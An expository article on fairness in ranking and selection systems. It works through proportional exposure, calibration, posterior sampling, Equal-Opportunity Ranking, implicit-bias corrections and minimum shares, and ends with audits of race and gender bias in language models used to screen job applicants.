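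To address this problem, Morik and colleagues designed a system that uses the formula for corrected clicks to estimate how relevant each item is, not only how the items rank. In a simulation with 30 news articles, the average error of raw click counts stayed at about 0.25, while the error of the corrected estimates approached zero as more readers arrived. A site can therefore estimate ratios well when it knows the position weights, every item gets seen and people click only on what they want. The system then moves up whichever group has had too little exposure for its estimated merit. Morik and colleagues prove that, when the targets are feasible, exposure converges to the proportions set by whatever merit estimates the site supplies, so wrong estimates lead to wrong shares.

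For sites that rely on learned models, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest calibrating the predictions so that, for example, about 30% of the items scored 0.3 are relevant. This would rule out arbitrary scales such as relevance plus 10, provided the site has some reliable clicks or labels to calibrate against. But calibration guarantees accuracy only on average. If a site gave every applicant the pool's average relevance, its scores would be perfectly calibrated, yet proportional exposure would give the best and worst applicants equal exposure.

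## What random error in the scores does to fairness

Calibrated scores are right on average but can be badly wrong about individuals. A site usually has more information about some groups than about others, and qualified people in the groups it has less information about can lose most of their exposure, even when their group gets exactly the exposure the proportional rule requires.

### Calibration

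Scores are calibrated within groups if a given score means the same thing for everyone who has it:

P(relevant | score s, group A) = P(relevant | score s, group B) = s, for every score s

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration at each score as the difference between the two groups' probabilities of being relevant. If 35% of the men and 25% of the women who score 0.3 are relevant, the difference is 10 percentage points, even though 0.3 may be right for the whole pool.

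Calibrated scores for a group add up, on average, to the number of qualified people in it. Suppose 20 of a group's 100 applicants are qualified. A perfectly accurate system gives those 20 a score of 1 and the rest 0, while a system that can't distinguish between applicants gives everyone 0.2. Both sets of scores are calibrated and add up to 20, so the proportional rule gives the group the same total exposure. But with the uninformative scores, 80% of that exposure goes to people who aren't qualified.

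A site could require its scores to be calibrated within ever smaller groups, such as women under 30 with a nursing degree. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) points out that only the best possible predictor meets this requirement when each group is one person. Even that predictor's scores can be very uncertain for people whose records contain little information.

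A score between 0 and 1 can reflect either disagreement among employers or the system's ignorance. In the case of the six software engineers, 77% of employers wanted the first woman, so even a perfectly informed site would score her 0.77. In college admissions, reviewers would either accept an applicant or not, so a score of 0.1 reflects what the system doesn't know.

### Fairness based on who is probably better

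*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, by Singh, Kempe and Joachims, argues that items should share attention because their merit is uncertain. Its axiom is that if item A has at least as much merit as item B with probability at least ρ, a fair site should treat A at least as well as B with probability at least ρ. The paper's example is two products with ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. Ten reviews are weak evidence that the first product is better, so always putting it on top would be unfair.

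Suppose the reviews make it 55% likely that the first product is better. The site should then put it on top 55% of the time and the second product on top 45% of the time. If each product had 10,000 reviews and the same average rating as before, the first would almost certainly be better and should nearly always come first. Exposure proportional to the ratings would give the first product 50.6% and the second 49.4% in both cases.

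For longer lists, the paper calls a ranking φ-fair (φ is the Greek letter phi) if

P(item i appears in the top k) ≥ φ × P(item i is truly among the k best), for every item i and every k

The probability on the right comes from the posterior distribution, which gives the probabilities of applicants' possible merits given the evidence. An applicant with a 40% chance of being the best must come first at least 40% of the time if φ is 1, and at least 20% of the time if φ is 0.5. If φ is 0, the site can rank applicants in any order.

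This definition uses only the order of merits. Squaring everyone's merit wouldn't change anyone's chance of being among the k best, so the site doesn't need a merit function, which matters so much under the proportional rule. The drawback is that the definition allows a steep drop in attention between people whose merits are known. If merit is the share of employers who want an applicant, and the site knows those shares exactly, the sorted list of the six software engineers is the only fully fair one.

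A site can achieve full fairness by posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. For each search, it draws a set of merits from the posterior distribution and sorts the items by those merits. Each item's chance of landing in a position then equals the probability that it deserves that position. For φ below 1, the site could sample in a fraction φ of searches and sort by expected merit in the rest, but a linear program finds ways to randomize the ranking that are more useful and just as fair.

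A ranking policy can be partly fair without being any less useful. In one of the paper's examples, searchers look only at the top two places. One item certainly has a merit of 1, and two others each have an even chance of 1 or 0. The most useful policy always puts the item whose merit is certain in the top two, and it achieves a φ of 6/7. Full fairness would reduce the expected total merit in those places from 1.5 to 1.46.

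Using only the order of merits creates a problem with long shots. Suppose one research project has a merit of 1 for certain, while another has a 1% chance of enormous merit and is otherwise worthless. A fully fair funder can put the long shot first only 1% of the time, however large its merit would be if it succeeded. Singh, Kempe and Joachims reply that a funder who wants breakthroughs should say so in its definition of merit, for example by using the probability that a project attracts more than 100,000 citations. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how much better a breakthrough is than an ordinary success and build the answer into merit.

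### Posterior sampling with films and conference papers

The paper tested posterior sampling on MovieLens, a dataset of 100,000 film ratings by 600 users. It ranked 40 films from one genre by average rating, using only a tenth of the ratings to estimate the averages. Full fairness lowered ranking quality, measured by normalised discounted cumulative gain, by less than one percentage point. The largest drop under any settings was 2%, which the paper calls substantial by industry standards. One reason full fairness lowered quality so little is that best-first ranking also does worse when the site doesn't know which films are best. Another is probably that average ratings are close together, so a somewhat wrong order lowers quality only slightly.

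At KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online, the researchers built a system that recommended papers to attendees. They randomly assigned people to best-first ranking, which 213 people used, or posterior sampling, which 248 used. A paper counted as exposed if the user scrolled to the page it was on. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and lowered the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.330 to 0.300.

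| Average per user | Best first | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pages viewed | 10.81 | 10.80 |
| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| PDFs read | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added | 0.32 | 0.61 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the paper concludes that fairness did not appear to hurt users much. That reading is generous, because users with the fair ranking read 28% fewer abstracts and added 41% fewer papers to their calendars, and a sample this small could easily miss a real loss. The researchers also had to assume how uncertain each score was. They reasoned that every accepted paper must interest somebody, so they gave a wide range of possible scores to papers that seemed to suit nobody. This assumption partly explains the extra exposure for neglected papers.

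### When the system knows less about one group

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) describes a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. The system has a lot of information about the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.9 and the other 9,000 a score of 0.01. It has too little information to distinguish between the 2,000 minority applicants, so it gives them all 0.1. The scores are calibrated, so about 990 majority applicants and 200 minority applicants are qualified. If staff read files in order of score, they will fill all 500 places before they reach any minority applicants.

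Disparate uncertainty occurs when scores are less informative for one group than for another. More data doesn't always remove it. For instance, some schools offer no advanced-placement courses, so their students have no grades from those courses for a model to use.

To see how proportional exposure handles this case, suppose staff have time to read 1,000 files, and let an applicant's exposure be the chance that staff read the file. The figures that follow are our own arithmetic from the scores in the example and don't appear in the paper. The scores add up to 1,190, so each applicant's exposure is

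exposure(i) = 1,000 × score(i) / 1,190 = 0.84 × score(i)

A person with a score of 0.9 has a 76% chance of being read, and a person with 0.1 has an 8.4% chance. Each applicant is also qualified with a probability equal to the score, so the expected number of qualified people whom staff find is

0.84 × sum of score(i)² = 0.84 × (810 + 0.9 + 20) = 698

For one group, dividing by the number of qualified members gives the chance that staff read a qualified member's file:

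0.84 × sum of score(i)² / sum of score(i)

The ratio of the two sums is 810.9/990, or 0.82, for the majority and 20/200, or 0.10, for the minority. A qualified majority applicant therefore has a 69% chance of being read, and a qualified minority applicant has an 8% chance. Yet both groups get the same exposure per unit of relevance, 0.84, so this outcome is fair under the proportional rule.

| How staff choose 1,000 files | Minority files read | Qualified people found | Chance of being read, if qualified: majority | Minority |
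|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first | 0 | 900 | 91% | 0% |
| Proportional, by group | 168 | 766 | 76% | 8% |
| Proportional, by individual | 168 | 698 | 69% | 8% |
| Equal shares of the qualified | 645 | 384 | 32% | 32% |
| At random | 167 | 99 | 8% | 8% |

Under proportional exposure, a qualified minority applicant does no better than in a random draw. The reason is the ratio of the two sums, which measures how well the system can tell a group's members apart. It equals 1 if a group's scores are all 0 or 1, and falls to the average score if everyone in the group has the same score. The minority gets its due number of readings, but the system spreads them over 2,000 people, of whom 1,800 aren't qualified.

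Posterior sampling doesn't help here. It would draw a yes or no for each applicant, with the score as the probability of a yes, and rank the yeses first. About 1,190 applicants would get a yes, and staff would read 1,000 of their files, so each applicant's chance of having their file read would again be about 0.84 times the score.

The qualified minority applicants have as much merit as the qualified majority applicants, but they get about an eighth of the exposure because the college knows less about them. This is a problem for the proportional rule because the argument for it appeals to merit. A defender could reply that a site can only act on what it knows, and that an applicant with a 10% chance of being qualified has a weak case for attention, but that reply doesn't show that the rule rewards merit.

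### Equal-Opportunity Ranking

Rastogi and Joachims propose Equal-Opportunity Ranking, under which anyone who stops reading at any point in the list should have seen the same fraction of each group's relevant people. For every k, it requires

sum of scores of group A in the top k / sum of all scores in A = sum of scores of group B in the top k / sum of all scores in B

This applies Hardt's criterion, treating a place in the top k as the opportunity. The paper justifies it by comparison with a lottery, where the order is random and relevant people have the same chance of being seen whichever group they belong to. Equal-Opportunity Ranking keeps this equality between groups but uses the scores to find relevant people sooner.

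A fixed list can't keep the two fractions exactly equal at every position, so the algorithm keeps them close:

1. Sort each group by score, highest first.
2. Take the best remaining person from each group and calculate the gap between the two fractions if that person came next.
3. Add the person who would leave the smaller gap.
4. Repeat until the list is complete.

For example, a medical trial has 17 candidates with detailed test records and 8 with none, and the scores in each group add up to 4. The top score is 0.9 in the first group and 0.6 in the second. Listing the 0.9 candidate first would leave a gap of 0.9/4, or 0.225, between the shares of each group's eligible people on the list. Listing the 0.6 candidate first leaves a gap of 0.15, so that candidate goes first. The 0.9 candidate goes second, which reduces the gap to 0.075. After four places, the list contains 45% of the first group's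 eligible people and 30% of the second's, a gap of 0.15, compared with 0.83 under best-first ranking and 0.29 under posterior sampling.

Proportional exposure has a gap of 0.58 in this example, but in the opposite direction from the college's. The undocumented group has as much total relevance as the other group and fewer than half as many members, so the rule fills most of the top places with its members. Proportional exposure can therefore hurt either group, depending on their sizes.

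The paper proves that the gap never exceeds

½ × (highest score in A / sum of scores in A + highest score in B / sum of scores in B)

This limit is 0.19 for the trial but 0.0007 for the college, because each applicant is a tiny part of a large group. The list also includes nearly as many relevant people as any list with the same gap, and exactly as many wherever the gap is zero. These guarantees hold for a single list, which suits a college that admits one class a year. Posterior sampling and amortised fairness are fair only on average over many rankings.

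The method assumes that scores are calibrated within each group, that reviewers recognise every relevant person they read about without bias, and that each person belongs to one group. It also doesn't change the order within each group. Among the 9,000 majority applicants who score 0.01, about 90 are qualified. Staff who read 1,000 files in this order would see none of those 90, because every majority file they read would be from someone who scores 0.9. The system's uncertainty harms those 90 people too, but they don't belong to a group that the method protects.

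In simulations with about 30 candidates in each group, the researchers added up the gaps at all positions to measure unfairness, and measured usefulness as the improvement over a random order:

| Method | Unfairness, very unequal uncertainty | Unfairness, slightly unequal uncertainty | Usefulness, very unequal uncertainty | Usefulness, slightly unequal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-Opportunity Ranking | 1.07 | 1.02 | 10.44 | 14.58 |
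| Best first | 15.41 | 2.63 | 12.11 | 14.62 |
| Proportional exposure, by group | 9.23 | 3.26 | 11.59 | 14.62 |
| Representation by group size | 11.09 | 2.42 | 10.07 | 14.49 |
| Posterior sampling | 11.77 | 4.49 | 7.66 | 12.81 |

Equal-Opportunity Ranking has low unfairness, as expected, because the algorithm minimises the gaps that the measure adds up, so its usefulness figures are more informative. The method lost 14% of the possible improvement over a random order when uncertainty was very unequal, and almost none when uncertainty was slightly unequal.

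The researchers also ranked people in 2018 census data from Alabama and New York by the predicted chance that they earned more than $50,000. The gap stayed close to zero when measured against actual incomes, both for two racial groups and for four. They couldn't run proportional exposure on lists this long, so the comparison with that rule comes from the simulations and small examples.

They then used the criterion to audit Amazon. They took search results that the news outlet The Markup collected, estimated each product's relevance with a public model, and compared Amazon's own brands with all others. At some positions, the results contained a larger share of the relevant Amazon products than of the relevant products from other brands. Rastogi and Joachims say this isn't conclusive evidence of unfairness. Their model used only product titles, while Amazon's may use star ratings and descriptions,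 so Amazon's products could have ranked higher for good reasons. A proper audit would need access to the company's own scores.

### Noise can also favour the less familiar group

In the college example, the scores already account for the system's uncertainty, which is why no minority applicant scores above 0.1. Raw test results and ratings often don't. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models a selector who sees each candidate's true quality plus random noise, with more noise for one group. Its example is recruiters who can judge candidates from their own country's schools more precisely than those from abroad. Their follow-up, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), extends the model to selectors who know how noisy the estimates are.

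Suppose two groups are the same size and have the same bell curve of true quality. The selector measures one group exactly, but noise doubles the spread of scores in the other. Selecting the top tenth of all scores takes 17% of the noisy group and only 3% of the other, because lucky errors push many ordinary candidates to the top. A selector who knows about the noise will instead estimate each candidate's quality, moving noisy scores most of the way back towards the average. The top tenth of these estimates contains 3% of the noisy group and 17% of the other. (These percentages, and the averages below, are calculated here from the model.)

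Emelianov and colleagues prove that this reversal occurs whenever the groups have the same true quality and fewer than half of the candidates are selected. They also examine a rule that requires the selector to take the same proportion of each group. In the example, the average quality of those selected, in standard deviations above the mean, is 0.96 with raw scores, 1.32 with equal proportions and 1.44 with the adjusted estimates. Equal proportions therefore improve on raw scores but do worse than the adjusted estimates, which make the best use of the information. If the noisier group is a minority and average quality isn't negative, the best selection is at most twice as good as the one with equal proportions.

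The 2020 paper also covers two-stage selection, in which the selector learns the true quality of everyone on a shortlist before making the final choice. This is closer to a ranking that people use to decide whose files to read. Shortlisting equal proportions of each group leads to a better final choice than shortlisting by raw score if the shortlist is barely longer than the number of places, or if it is very long, but can lead to a slightly worse one in between. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) notes that earlier models of this kind leave out how candidates respond to the selection procedure.

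Raw scores can be right on average for people of a given quality, while calibrated scores are right on average for people with a given score. Proportional exposure multiplies every score by the same number, so a person whose raw scores are right on average gets about the right exposure over many independent estimates. Calibration pulls uncertain scores towards the group's average, which shifts exposure from the best members of a poorly understood group to the worst. A site that calibrates its scores to make ratios meaningful may therefore create the disparity in the college example. Raw scores are not a general solution, though, because averaging does not help a person whose one estimate is badly wrong, and the college has no informative raw scores for its minority applicants.

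### What equal shares cost the searcher

In the college example, equal shares reduce the number of qualified people found from 900 to 384, which isn't enough to fill 500 places. Staff would need to read about 1,303 files to fill the class, compared with 716 under individual proportional exposure and 556 under best-first ranking. A college might reasonably accept twice the reading for a decision that shapes people's lives, but an employer with one vacancy and an afternoon to fill it might not.

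*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) proves that when two groups have the same proportion of qualified people, equal shares direct most of a scarce resource to the group the system knows less about, and that the loss of usefulness has no upper limit. For example, suppose two groups each have 10,000 members, 100 of them qualified. The system knows exactly who is qualified in one group but can't tell in the other, and staff can read 100 files. Best-first ranking finds 100 qualified people, and proportional exposure finds about 50. Equal shares find about two, because staff must read 99 files from the unknown group and one from the other.

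Moving from proportional exposure to equal shares raises a qualified person's chance from 0.5% to 1% in the unknown group and lowers it from 50% to 1% in the known group. This hardly seems a gain for fairness, because the unknown group's gain is tiny compared with the known group's loss. The college example is a much better case for equal shares, because the minority's chance rises from 8% to 32%.

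Bachmat and Livni Navon suggest a weaker condition, achievable equal opportunity. It requires staff to find the same fraction, in each group, of the qualified people they could have found by spending all their time on that group. The college's staff could find 900 qualified people in the majority or 100 in the minority. If they read 500 files from each group, they find half of each number, 450 and 50, which is enough to fill the class. A qualified majority applicant then has a 45% chance of being read, and a qualified minority applicant has a 25% chance. With two groups, the most useful selection that meets this condition finds at least half as many qualified people as best-first ranking.

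The condition leaves part of the disadvantage it is supposed to address in place, because a group that the system scores inaccurately has fewer achievable successes and so a weaker claim to exposure. But it can't make the reading almost useless, as equal shares can, and it gives the college's qualified minority applicants a substantial chance, which proportional exposure does not.

### Better information later

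Rastogi and Joachims argue that their method also gives the system more human judgements about the group whose scores are least certain, which it can use to make better predictions later. Best-first ranking produces no judgements about the college's minority applicants, so their scores might stay at 0.1 forever. Proportional exposure produces 168 per 1,000 files read, and equal shares produce 645.

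Singh, Kempe and Joachims add an argument about incentives. In their example, a job portal recommends one person. It knows that a majority candidate has a merit of 1 and that one of n minority candidates is slightly better, but not which one. A portal that aims only for good recommendations picks the majority candidate and loses almost nothing by not knowing who is best. Under full fairness, it must choose among the minority candidates at random. With 100 of them, the expected merit of its recommendation falls to about 0.01, which gives the portal a strong reason to identify the best candidate but leaves employers with terrible recommendations until it does.

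The college's incentives are similar. Suppose it learned to predict minority applicants as accurately as majority ones, giving 200 minority applicants a score of 0.9 and the rest about 0.01. With 1,000 files to read, best-first ranking would still find 900 qualified people, so the college would gain nothing by learning more. Proportional exposure would find 818 instead of 698. Equal shares would find 900 instead of 384, the same number as best-first ranking, and staff would read the files of 76% of the qualified people in each group.

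Neither paper measures how much predictions improve after people review more uncertain cases. More reviews improve predictions only if something in the files distinguishes qualified applicants from the rest. If the minority applicants' schools offer no advanced courses, reading 645 files will identify about 65 qualified people this year but may not help the system recognise next year's. The college might do better to collect other evidence, such as a test or a sample of work. A college that reads applications every year can benefit from its earlier reviews, but an employer who spends an afternoon reviewing uncertain profiles on a hiring site mostly improves the results for other employers.

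## What happens when the scores are biased against a group

A system can also score a whole group too low, and more data of the same kind won't remove this error. Suppose a hiring site has equal numbers of male and female applicants who are equally relevant on average, but the system scores each woman at 0.8 times her true relevance. Under the proportional-exposure rule, the men get 1/1.8 of the exposure, or 55.6%, and the women get 0.8/1.8, or 44.4%. Both groups get the same exposure per unit of score, so Singh and Joachims's fairness ratio is 1. Calculated with true relevance instead of scores, the ratio is 1.25.

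Best-first ranking would hurt the women more. If true relevance runs evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, no woman scores above 0.8, and the top tenth of the pool consists entirely of men. Proportional exposure limits the damage, but a site that checks only the fairness ratio will never notice it. (Worked figures in this section that name no source are calculated here.)

### When biased clicks become the next scores

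Suppose the error comes from employers, who click on women 20% less often than on equally good men after looking at both. If the site uses raw click counts as its next scores, the employers' bias multiplies the gap in exposure that already exists:

women's next score / men's next score = (women's exposure / men's exposure) × 0.8

The first scores have a ratio of 0.8, so exposure does too, and the clicks have a ratio of 0.64. The next round lowers the click ratio to 0.51. The tenth set of scores has a ratio of 0.11, which leaves the women with less than 10% of the exposure.

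This is a version of the rich-get-richer feedback loop that the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes for position bias. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated such a loop in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* and found that its effects were generally stronger for users from the minority group. But their result concerns the people who receive recommendations, not the items recommended.

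Inverse propensity weighting, the usual correction for position, divides each group's clicks by the attention the group received. The ratio of 0.64 becomes 0.64/0.8, or 0.8, and stays at 0.8 in every later round. The correction keeps the gap from growing but can't remove the original 20% gap, because employers clicked less often on the women they did see.

Correcting the clicks can remove an error that starts with the system. If employers judged men and women alike, and the first scores were too low only because the system had learned from old data, corrected clicks would bring the ratio to 1 in the next round, while raw clicks would leave it at 0.8 indefinitely.

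### A model of group membership bias

Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, give the standard treatment of searchers who undervalue a group. They cite several user studies as evidence that such bias exists, including the TaskRabbit experiment and one in which people rated search results about careers more highly when the results fitted stereotypes. Their model is

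probability that a searcher who sees the item finds it attractive = β × relevance

where β is 1 for most items and less than 1 for items from the affected group. Searchers click on what they see and find attractive. In this model, prejudice removes a random fraction of the clicks that a group should have received, much as a low position does, so dividing the group's scores by β restores them on average.

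The model works only where relevance can be defined independently of searchers' reactions. Vardasbi and colleagues think it can be in hiring and college entrance, but not in a search for a roommate, where the searcher's own preference determines who is relevant. Under Singh and Joachims's definition, however, employers' prejudice lowers the women's relevance itself, so the scores contain no error to correct.

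The theorems cover a system that sorts items into relevant and not relevant. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the fraction of the affected group's relevant items that still look relevant after searchers have undervalued them. If scores run evenly from 0 to 1 and anything above 0.5 counts as relevant, then

ν = 2 − 1/β, or 0 if that is negative

Vardasbi and colleagues derive three consequences:

- Under the group form of proportional exposure, the affected group's target exposure, relative to the other group's, is ν times what it should be.
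- Under equal expected exposure, the target changes by roughly a constant times the logarithm of the number of truly relevant items divided by the number that look relevant.
- Ranking quality falls roughly in a straight line as ν falls.

When β is 0.8, ν is 0.75. When β is 0.6, ν is only a third, and when β is 0.5 or less, ν is zero, so none of the group's relevant items count as relevant and the group is due no exposure. A yes-or-no cut-off therefore makes the bias worse than using the scores directly, which would set the group's relative exposure at 0.8, 0.6 or 0.5 of the right level.

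### Estimating the bias by assuming that the groups are equal

Engineers can measure position bias by moving an item to a different place. They can't move an applicant to a different group, so they need some other way to find β. Vardasbi and colleagues assume that the true relevances of both groups have the same distribution, and proceed as follows:

1. Collect both groups' scores, already corrected for position, from many queries where the bias is likely to be similar.
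2. Divide the affected group's scores by a trial value of β.
3. Measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves.
4. Repeat for other values, and keep the one that brings the distributions closest together.

The researchers tested the correction on the 2009 results of the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, treating exam scores as true relevance. They grouped students by postcode and an official birth category to simulate about 2,900 queries, then multiplied the scores of one gender by about 0.6, with some random variation between queries. The correction raised that group's target exposure from 0.600 to 0.901 of the right level. On five other collections, of web pages, films and academic papers, it rose from 0.60–0.77 to 0.93–0.96.

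The exam result is the weakest of these. The method estimated β as 0.547 instead of 0.6, and dividing by a number that is too small makes the group's corrected scores about 10% too high. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) uses the same exam and reports that men averaged 30.79 and women 21.24, on results that ranged from −86 to 424. Measured from the bottom of that range, the women's average is about 8% lower than the men's. The method appears to have corrected for this gap as if it were part of the bias, so the remaining error favours women.

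All of these tests used simulated bias that followed the model. They are good evidence that the method can recover a roughly constant factor, but they can't show that real employers' prejudice takes that form. For example, an employer might undervalue average women but recognise outstanding ones.

### Whether the correction turns merit into equality

Vardasbi and colleagues worry that their assumption could defeat the purpose of merit-based fairness. If the groups are equally relevant in every search, proportional exposure gives them equal average exposure, which is the same as demographic parity. They call this problem "equality-instead-of-equity" and address it by pooling many queries.

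Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women in searches for nurses and for engineers, and employers undervalue women by 20% in both. For simplicity, the site matches the groups' average scores instead of their whole distributions:

| Search | Men's relevance | Women's relevance | Women's score | Corrected search by search | Corrected over both searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
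| Engineers | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Correcting each search separately makes the groups' average scores equal in every search. In the search for nurses, this even implies that employers undervalue the men. Over both searches together, the women's scores average 0.40 and the men's 0.50. Using these averages gives the right factor of 0.8 and recovers every true relevance.

Pooling only partly addresses the worry, because the correction still makes the groups equal across the whole pool. If women really were 10% less relevant across all these jobs, the correction would erase that difference too. The result also depends on which jobs a site pools. Pooling only engineering jobs would raise women to equality in engineering, but adding nursing jobs to the pool would not.

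The correction also requires the bias to be similar throughout the pool. If employers undervalued women only as engineers, the women's scores would be 0.60 and 0.32, and the site would estimate a factor of 0.92, giving female nurses too much exposure and female engineers too little. Vardasbi and colleagues tried a milder mixture, with factors of 0.6 and 0.8, and found that correction still improved the rankings when the pools were large enough. Quality levelled off at about 10 queries per pool when β was 0.8 and about 100 when it was 0.6. Below those sizes, the corrected rankings were worse than the biased ones.

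They defend the assumption by arguing that, without a good reason to think two groups differ, it is only reasonable to treat them as the same. This seems a fair default, but a site often has good reason to think the groups differ. The correction improved ranking quality in 30 of 32 versions of the web-search data. In the other two, the affected items were really only 0.3 times as relevant as the others.

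A correction that assumes women and men are equally relevant on average brings exposure closer to what it should be when the real gap in relevance is smaller than the bias. Suppose women's true average relevance is r times men's, with r at most 1. Uncorrected scores make women's exposure relative to men's β times what it should be, and the correction makes it 1/r times what it should be, so the correction helps when r is larger than β. If both are 0.8, women should get 44.4% of the exposure. The biased scores give them 39.0% and the corrected scores give them 50%, so the two errors are about the same size.

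### Minimum shares and implicit bias

Economists and computer scientists had already used the same model to study quotas. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) analyse the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In their model, a committee picks a few finalists from a majority and a minority group with the same distribution of true potential. Because of implicit (unconscious) bias, the committee sees each minority candidate's potential divided by a number greater than 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether the rule raises the finalists' total potential.

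They mostly assume that potential follows a power law, in which a few people achieve vastly more than the rest, as with scientists' citation counts. A parameter δ sets how extreme this is, with smaller values meaning more extreme. Take the case where the committee always prefers majority candidates and picks two finalists. If δ is 1, the second-best majority candidate can be expected to have half the potential of the best. With a minority pool a times as large, its best member can be expected to have √a times the potential of the best majority candidate. Replacing the second finalist with that person is an improvement if √a is more than a half, so the minority needs more than a quarter as many candidates. For other values of δ, the condition is

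a > (δ / (1 + δ))^(1 + δ)

Milder bias makes the rule harder to justify on these grounds, because a committee that judges reasonably well passes over minority candidates mostly when they are weaker. With groups of equal size and δ = 1, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula implies that the rule helps only if the committee sees less than about 54% of minority candidates' potential. If the committee sees 80%, the rule lowers the expected quality of the finalists.

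The result reverses if potential has an upper limit. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, with two finalists and groups of equal size, the rule helps at any level of bias once there are enough applicants. The best people in a large pool are all close to the limit, so even a slight bias pushes every minority candidate's score below those of the top majority candidates. So whether a reserved place improves the shortlist can depend as much on how talent is distributed as on how biased the committee is.

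Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi extend the idea to full rankings by requiring a minimum share of the affected group in the top k places, for every k. If the bias multiplies every score in a group by the same factor, the order within the group stays the same, so the site can recover the true best-first list if it knows how many members of each group belong in the top k. If utility has the same distribution in each group, the expected number is k times the group's share of the pool, which the site can calculate without estimating β. Celis and colleagues prove that when utility is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, using this number as the minimum recovers almost all the utility lost to bias in a long list.

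They also ran simulations with exam scores, ranking 1,000 candidates for 100 places. Minimum shares made the biased rankings more useful as long as they did not exceed the group's share of candidates, and made rankings only slightly less useful when there was no bias. But when the researchers raised women's scores so that their average matched men's, and then filled 10,000 college places, minimum shares helped only when set between 11% and 19.4%. Women were about 25% of the candidates, but their scores varied less than men's, which probably explains why fewer of them belonged at the very top. Equal averages are therefore not enough to justify a minimum share equal to the group's share of candidates.

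Minimum shares might also make selection committees less biased. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) studies whether this could happen over repeated selections, as committees see how good more of the underrepresented candidates are. None of this supports proportional exposure in particular. Celis and colleagues are trying to reproduce the list that best-first ranking would give with accurate scores, and that list would still give some candidates much more attention than others who are nearly as good.

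### How language models treat applicants from different groups

Employers now use language models to screen applications, and researchers test these models with pairs of résumés that differ only in signs of identity. Since the qualifications in each pair are the same, a difference in treatment is a fairly direct measure of group bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) report the largest comparison of models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They wrote candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States and gave each profile a distinctively black or white name. They then asked 14 models whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no, using 24,024 pairs per model.

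| | Race gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Models from 2024 to 2026 | From no significant gap to 3.01 in favour of black names | From no significant gap to 5.80 in favour of women |

The oldest model favoured white names about as much as human employers have in field experiments. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues suggest that companies' later training first overcorrected the bias in the original data and then moved towards neutrality, though they did not test this explanation.

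Other tests find a bias in favour of men. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior one. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, the male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller test of four models used the same wording for both genders and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male version got a significantly higher estimate from three models acting as ordinary recruiters and from one acting as a senior recruiter.

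The size of these gaps is useful for comparison, although salary is not the same as relevance. If a system scored women 2.7% too low, proportional exposure would give them 49.3% of the exposure instead of 50%.

Small changes in a test can alter whether it finds bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which realistic context produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of black and female candidates, despite simple instructions to avoid bias. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a test with 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender under its main conditions.

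Most of these studies ask for a separate decision or estimate about each person. But in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), who work mainly for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, ranked 100 invented candidates for five jobs and then added signs of gender, age, disability and other traits. Changes in scores and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers set, but some changes in rank were borderline, so a score gap small enough to pass an audit can still move people up or down a list.

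These findings make any fixed correction risky. Suppose a site raised women's scores to offset the bias it had measured in GPT-3.5-turbo. If it then switched to a model that already favoured women, the correction would add to the new model's bias. The site would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

### Audits of hiring systems in use

The cause of a gap is harder to find in a working system because real applicants differ in their qualifications. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the applications from black candidates, 25.87% went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on black applicants under American employment standards. The equivalent figure for Asian candidates was 14.74%. Adverse impact is measured by comparing groups'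 success rates, so it can arise from scores that are too low or from real differences in what the scores measure.

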